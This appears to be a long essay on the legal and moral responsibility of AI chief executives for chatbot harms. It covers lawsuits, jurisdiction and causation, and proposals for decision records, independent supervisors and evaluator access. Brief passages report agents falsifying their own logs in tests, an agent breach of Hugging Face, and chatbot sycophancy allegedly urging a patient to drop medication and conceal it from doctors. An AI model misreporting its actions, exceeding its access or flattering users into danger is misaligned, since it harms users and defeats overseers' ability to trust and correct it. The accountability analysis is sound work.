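Two official inquiries could lead to further claims. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, after the Hugging Face breach. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) names Altman in its title, but the stated question is whether OpenAI broke consumer law. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. NPR describes it as an investigation of OpenAI, not of Altman.

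### Bereaved families

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that long conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death, and that Altman knowingly rushed the launch of GPT-4o and bypassed safety checks. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT, at least in part. It also said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

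A California court has since grouped twelve such cases to manage them together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion to group them discussed eight, five of which involve deaths. In four, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That law would be difficult to apply to a chief executive who never saw the conversation, because it requires the act to be deliberate.

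One of the newer suits closely resembles the hypothetical heart-medication case. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her seizure medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' claim that GPT-4o planned the reduction over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. They have sued both OpenAI and Altman. The company called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it had since discontinued the model, but it had not yet filed an answer in court.

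The family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. This bears on causal control because it suggests that the company knew how to impose a stricter rule and chose not to, but it doesn't show that Altman made that choice. The Florida Attorney General describes the OpenAI Foundation as responsible for publishing the Model Spec.

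The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, also sued OpenAI and Altman in October. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that the company neither warned them nor alerted the authorities. That claim depends more on whether OpenAI should have built a way to alert parents than on a single bad answer.

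A federal judge has made one ruling in a case against Altman over two deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and relatives allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and his mother's in state court. The defendants argued that the federal suit should not proceed while the state case was pending. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, reasoning that a chatbot might encourage self-harm without encouraging harm to others, or the reverse. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the ruling as letting both cases continue, not as deciding who caused the deaths.

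A ruling about Mark Zuckerberg suggests how a court may treat broad accusations against Altman. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Zuckerberg as a defendant in more than two dozen suits over harm to children from social media. The plaintiffs had accused him of directing Meta to conceal the risks, but the judge found that they gave too little detail about what he had done and held that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient". That decision doesn't bind the state courts in Florida, Texas or California, but it suggests that the specific allegations will matter much more to the families' and states' cases than paragraph 28.

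### The founders of Character.AI

The best-known early case concerned Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died, naming the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, among the defendants. Shazeer had been the chief executive, though Character.AI was not a frontier company in the sense that OpenAI is.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The settlement, announced in January 2026 with several others, also covered the founders, so the claims against them ended without establishing what either founder had decided or known.

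### Musk and Grok

French prosecutors have pursued Musk further than any American prosecutor is known to have pursued an AI chief executive. Their inquiry into his social network, X, began with alleged abuse of algorithms and grew to cover sexual deepfakes made with Grok and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April 2026. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

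In French criminal procedure, formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. As far as is publicly known, the judges have not yet acted on the request. Musk denied the original accusations in 2025 and called the inquiry politically motivated.

Civil claims over Grok have mostly targeted the company behind it. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026, alleging that it misled consumers about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy" mode for sexual images (Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*). Neither state is reported to have sued Musk himself. Musk's second court dispute with OpenAI, due to go to trial on 15 March 2027, is about competition between chatbots, not how they behave (Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*, 2026).

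### Quoting chief executives without suing them

In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They did not sue any chief executives, but their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund and others) relies heavily on chief executives' statements, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Zuckerberg's concerns about keeping control of superintelligence.

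Suing the companies without naming their chief executives makes sense because the plaintiffs want a court order, not damages. An order against OpenAI could stop a training run whoever the chief executive was, and leaving Altman out avoids an argument about his personal role. The executives' remarks can still be evidence of what the companies knew, but most of them are general warnings. The agent incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

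They must also show that they are entitled to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged conduct. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert resources to deal with a threat to its mission. If the plaintiffs fail the test, a court could reject the suit without deciding whether frontier AI is dangerous.

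### Can a court in Florida judge an executive in California?

Altman lives in California, so he has little reason to contest a California court's authority over him. Florida and Texas each have to show that he has a sufficient connection to the state, and OpenAI's millions of customers there don't automatically establish one.

Paragraph 28 is in the jurisdiction section of Florida's complaint, which helps explain its emphasis on personal participation. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Supreme Court of Florida refused to let a woman sue the chief executive of Southland, the company that ran 7-Eleven, for failing to provide proper security at a Florida store. He worked in Texas and had acted only for the company. But the court suggested that the result might be different for fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", perhaps partly to fit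 that exception.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Calder v. Jones* (1984) also helps the states. It allowed an actress to sue the *National Enquirer*'s Florida-based editor in California because he had intentionally aimed a damaging article at her there. A chief executive who approved advertising aimed at parents in Texas would be in a similar position, but one who approved a feature for users worldwide would have a stronger argument that the state's courts lack jurisdiction over them.

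### Who caused the harm?

In most of these cases, somebody else acted between the company's decision and the injury. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing Musk's AI business over sexualised images of her. The company argues that it did not determine what users typed, but Asato says it rewrote their requests to add graphic details (Boursorama's *SpaceXSI de Musk rejette toute responsabilité*).

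A user's own act can break the legal chain of causation, and courts have often treated suicide as such an act. But this defence is much weaker if a precaution should have prevented that act. Foreseeability also changes over time. By the time Wan died, OpenAI had publicly described GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the Raines had sued six months earlier.

A claim against a chief executive requires proof of one more causal step than a claim against the company. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a chatbot's flattery contributed to a death, and 70% likely that the chief executive's decision produced the flattery. If the two questions are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%, just under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Jurors generally decide each element separately, so the plaintiff might still win. But the lower combined probability helps explain why a case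 that is strong against a company can be weak against its chief executive.

### Speech and products

AI companies have also argued that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, but the question is unsettled. In an early ruling in the Garcia case, the judge accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected (The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026)). In a suit over the Florida State shooting, a widow argues that the First Amendment can't protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A free speech defence is less promising for an executive who misled customers, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

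Strict liability for defects normally applies to products and not services, so it also matters whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". Lawyers disagree about what Garcia decided on this point. The National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq describes the question as still open. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the judge treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned its design, and did so before anyone had presented evidence at trial. The question matters less to chief executives than to their companies, because strict liability seldom applies to a company's officers.

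Companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Plaintiffs try to avoid it by challenging the chatbot's design. This approach also suits a claim against a chief executive, who is much more likely to have approved a design than to have seen a conversation.

### What discovery could add

Discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, can uncover private records that add a lot to a dispute about what executives intended. In Musk's suit over OpenAI's charitable mission, it produced a private note from 2017 in which Greg Brockman wrote about publicly committing to the nonprofit structure: "if three months later, we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Mint's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI and Microsoft case heads to jury trial* (2026) reports that the judge cited his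 notes and emails when she allowed the fraud claims to go to trial. OpenAI called the suit baseless.

In a case about sycophancy, the most useful records would show who received the expert testers' comments in April 2025 and who decided not to require a test for it. In a case about the GPT-4o launch, they would include any reply from Altman to the staff who wanted more time. The Wan family would want records showing who set the rules on medical advice and whether anyone had proposed a stricter one.

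Lawyers may find it hard to question a chief executive directly. Florida, Texas and California all recognise some form of the *apex doctrine*, which lets courts block the questioning of a senior executive who has no special personal knowledge of the dispute. This stops plaintiffs from using a deposition to pressure a company. The doctrine is harder to invoke for an executive whose own decisions are at issue, so suing Altman personally may help the plaintiffs get his testimony even if they never collect money from him.

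The records could also clear him by showing that he delegated a decision to a competent person and never received the warning, or that he asked for a longer test and accepted a reasonable explanation of why it was unnecessary. The public may not learn what the records show, since a settlement can end a case before trial and leave most of the documents confidential.

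## What would a chief executive have to do to meet this responsibility?

A chief executive who wants to be able to answer for a system has to start preparing before the launch. Court records may show what the executive knew and decided, but only years later and only if a case gets that far.

According to van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond control* (2023), someone responsible for an outcome must know at least one workable way of achieving it in normal circumstances, keep checking that it works, and step in when it doesn't. This doesn't require guaranteeing that nothing will go wrong. In the paper's example, the director of a public transport company must see that the company hires qualified drivers and maintains its vehicles, but need not be able to prevent a terrorist attack. The four grounds suggest four duties of this kind for a chief executive.

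| Ground | Duty | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal control | Keep a tested authority to stop a launch or withdraw a system | When someone last used or rehearsed it, and how long it took |
| Epistemic access | Look for likely faults and disclose serious ones | Which tests could block a launch, and their results |
| Benefit | Set money aside for people the system harms | The size of the fund and who decides claims |
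| Influence | Support rules that would also bind rivals | The company's position on particular bills |

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A company could rehearse a rollback like this when there is no emergency, with a junior employee raising the alarm, and publish how long it took. The chief executive also has to make sure that staff test for the faults earlier models had and that someone looks for new ones, rather than only reading the warnings that happen to arrive. A company can keep its training methods secret, but it should tell users if its chatbot flatters people who are ill.

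Benefiting from a system brings a duty to have money ready to compensate the people it injures. If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously injured 50 of them a year, at an average cost of $2 million each, compensating them all would cost $100 million a year, or 20 cents per user. People independent of the company should decide the claims, and victims should have to show that the chatbot contributed to the injury but not that anyone was careless. A catastrophe would exhaust such a fund, so companies would also need to pool money, as American law requires nuclear power companies to do.

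Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is an example of using influence to support binding rules. The Decoder reports that he no longer considers transparency laws sufficient. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that can block or withdraw a model. Anthropic's policy framework of the same name would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them publicly. But the four dangers do not include flattery, so a chatbot that encouraged people to stop taking their medication might pass the tests.

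### A named owner for each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues published a much more detailed proposal in October 2026. They want companies to say who inside the company can stop a system, who answers for approving it, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer includes a person's name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything may say so instead. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which they disclose.

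The first measure is a written record of every consequential decision, started before the company acts. In it, the company notes who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether the company could still reverse it. What happened afterwards is added later.

The named owner has to be senior enough to be held accountable for the decision. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead, and the public summary leaves out the challenger's name. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished.

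The chief executive would require a separate register for AI agents, because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it is no longer involved. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A system separate from the agent would log its actions, since the agents in OpenAI's tests falsified their own logs.

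After a serious failure, reviewers would judge the decision rather than the outcome. They would ask whether the person responsible for the decision disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against critics. Judging people by results can make them avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. It also rewards careless people who were lucky and leaves reviewers more open to hindsight bias.

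Keeping such records isn't enough. Naming an owner has no practical effect if a review can't lead to a correction or a penalty. If staff record a challenge after the decision, the file shows that someone listened, but not that the challenge could have changed anything. If the chatbot company had filed its employees' warning the day after the launch, the file would have differed from a proper one only in its timestamp.

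### A supervisor with the power to stop

The second measure would place an independent team inside each company, with the same access as employees and the power to stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. All participating companies would contribute to a fund that pays the team.

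The idea comes from bank supervision, where a supervisor can ask a question, then issue a warning, then give an order. Bankers take the warning seriously because an order may follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always work. The Swiss regulator had been worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A half-hearted company could rename its evaluator a supervisor and change nothing else. It could also add exceptions until the team no longer saw the important parts, or write the triggers so they never applied. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension.

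Even a fully independent supervisor might have been unable to stop the flattering chatbot. An update can make a model more agreeable without using much computing power or making it more capable, so the list of actions would need to cover known behavioural faults.

### Time to build and time to check

The third measure is to publish two figures for each new generation of frontier system. The first is the time from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope the team set beforehand. The company would also publish a rule stating what reviewers must finish before the company takes the next major step.

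The purpose is to reveal *review debt*, the unresolved questions about one generation that a company carries into the next. Suppose a company builds a new model every *b* months and its only review team needs *c* months per model, where *c* is larger than *b*. The team finishes reviewing the *k*th model

*c* + (*k* − 1)(*c* − *b*)

months after that model is ready. If building takes three months and checking takes five, the review of the fourth model ends 11 months late, by which time the company has built three more. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still finish two months after the next model was ready.

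No ratio of the two figures makes a company safe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. A company could also start the first clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it omits the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to keep both clocks and save the raw logs.

A company could publish these figures on its own, but giving an outsider the power to stop the company would require a contract, which might take effect only once enough rivals had signed. Lasting enforcement would require a law, because a company is most likely to abandon a contract when stopping would be most expensive.

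### What exists now

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly assigns responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models, by dividing it into four jobs. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives in charge of areas such as research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and an executive who doesn't run those areas supports and monitors how they manage them. Internal or external auditors check whether the arrangements are adequate. The company must give all these people enough resources.

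It is useful to separate the person who checks a model from the one who wants to ship it, but the public may never learn who held each job. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could write these responsibilities into its own rules.

Companies that sign the code must also send in a report on a model before releasing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but they don't need approval. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it. The Act itself is stronger because it lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU and fine the company if it refuses.

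Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework both name their decision-makers. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares with eleven other companies' frameworks, these were the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company's document lets an outside evaluator block a release.

Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Other evaluators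 have weaker rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, still needs approval to publish.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about Anthropic's systems. That would help outsiders learn more about the systems, though Anthropic still chooses who gets access.

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Its assessors can see some of the same material as its researchers, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, but thezvi notes that it can't publish information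 from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers a central part of the job.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Can an outsider stop a release? |
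|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A report to regulators before release | Not under the code; the AI Act lets the Commission act against a model in the EU |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Knowledge of who has the final say | No |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Employee-like access and the right to publish | No such power announced |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Access for particular projects | No such power announced |
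| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Employee-like access and a power to halt | Yes, above a set level of capability |
| Agency proposed by Amodei | Mandatory testing by third parties | Yes, the agency could |

An evaluator without a veto can still have some influence, because a chief executive who knows that METR will publish its findings has a reason to fix any faults beforehand. But that pressure depends on customers, investors or regulators caring about the report, and a report published after launch comes too late for the first people the system harms.

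### Taking responsibility by declaring it

A chief executive could also announce that they take full responsibility for whatever the system does. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens suggested something similar for autonomous weapons. As a condition of the job, a military commander would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for the weapons' actions.

Kiener objects that blame requires fault, which a declaration can't create. Whether a commander is to blame depends on whether she was careless, whatever she has declared. But he thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as a promise creates an obligation. Victims have an interest in someone owing them an explanation, and in being able to release that person from the obligation. Only people involved in developing or using the system can take on this role. A stranger who claimed responsibility would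 have nothing to explain and might insult the victim.

The declaration would change little in the heart-medication case, since the chief executive approved the launch and already owes the woman an explanation. It would be more useful in the AI bookkeeper case, because the bakery's owner would know which of 200 people to ask. Kiener also thinks accepting answerability in advance could be a condition of some jobs, and running a frontier AI company seems a good candidate.

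An apology admits responsibility as well as expressing regret, but it may contain very little information. A chief executive who says only "I take full responsibility" gives the person harmed nothing to check. Saying "I read the warning on 3 May and approved the launch anyway" would let that person know who made the decision and what they knew. A company's lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer statement. In California, for instance, an expression of sympathy after an accident is not admissible as proof of liability, but an admission of fault can be.

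A pledge can create a new duty. Van de Poel and Sand argue that people can take responsibility for something they don't yet control, and that doing so obliges them to gain the control they need. Whether people are obliged to take responsibility in the first place depends on how serious the problem is, how well placed they are to deal with it and how closely they are connected to it. For the head of a frontier company, all three considerations will often support such an obligation.

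When Altman promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, he took on a duty to arrange it. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni says he asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer. Balesni isn't a neutral witness, and OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement. But because Altman made the commitment publicly, Balesni and everyone else can judge the company against it.

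### Could the records backfire?

A plaintiff's lawyer could use a written warning as evidence, so executives may prefer to discuss problems by telephone. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a record also protects someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This should reassure careful executives, but careless ones will still have good reason to write nothing down. Investors, insurers and customers could refuse to deal with a company that keeps no records, at least until a law requires companies to keep them.

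Another answer is to keep some safety documents out of court. A 2005 American law does this for certain analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organisations. This protection encourages candour, but extending it to AI companies could deny the woman the warning she needs to prove her claim. It would be fairer to protect the analysis that staff write after an accident and leave the original decision record open to the court.

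Named owners may also become too cautious. Suppose a medical feature would prevent 100 serious injuries a year and cause five. An executive who has to answer only for the five may withhold it, resulting in 95 more serious injuries a year. Companies should therefore record decisions to hold back as well as decisions to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that judging the decision process reduces the problem but does not remove it.

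A chief executive can also have someone else recorded as responsible for a decision. For example, a product manager who "owns" a launch could become the scapegoat even though the chief executive set its date and testing budget. The company should record the date and the budget as separate decisions owned by the chief executive.

Reviewers who check only the process could excuse a bad decision. A chief executive could disclose all the evidence, admit the uncertainty and avoid retaliating against critics, but answer their warning only by saying that users love the product. That would satisfy the four questions Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to ask. Reviewers should also ask whether the reply was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Ideally, some of them would read the record before learning the outcome.

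### A defensible launch

In the heart-medication case, good user ratings couldn't answer a warning about flattery, so the chief executive should have ordered a test.

Staff could have written 500 conversations in which a user proposes something medically dangerous, such as stopping a prescribed drug, and compared how often the old and new versions encouraged it. The chief executive would have set the pass mark before seeing the results. If the old version had encouraged the user in 10 conversations and the new one in 55, the right decision would have been to delay the launch until staff fixed the problem.

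Suppose instead that the new version never encouraged the user. Launching could then be reasonable, but some risk would remain. If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 500 trials that is 0.6%. If users had a million such conversations a week, up to 6,000 could go wrong, even if the test conversations were typical of real ones. The company should therefore release the new version to a small share of users first and monitor medical conversations closely.

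The chief executive's record might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Release to 1% of users; the chief executive, by name |
| Warning | Several employees report that the new version flatters people |
| Evidence | No dangerous encouragement in 500 medical conversations; user ratings given little weight |
| Uncertainty | A failure rate of up to 0.6%, or more if real users behave differently |
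| Reply to the staff | The test addresses the medical risk; flattery about money and relationships still needs testing before a wider release |
| Stop | The engineer on duty can restore the old version without asking; the last rehearsal took 40 minutes |
| Next review | In 14 days, with the employees who raised the warning |

The woman might still have been in that 1% and received the same bad advice. The chief executive would then owe her an explanation of the test and its limits, and the company would have to look for other patients who had received similar replies. The fund would pay her hospital bill. She might reasonably think that the pass mark was too low or the trial too large, and she could use the record to argue this. In the original case, the record would have contained no reply to the staff.
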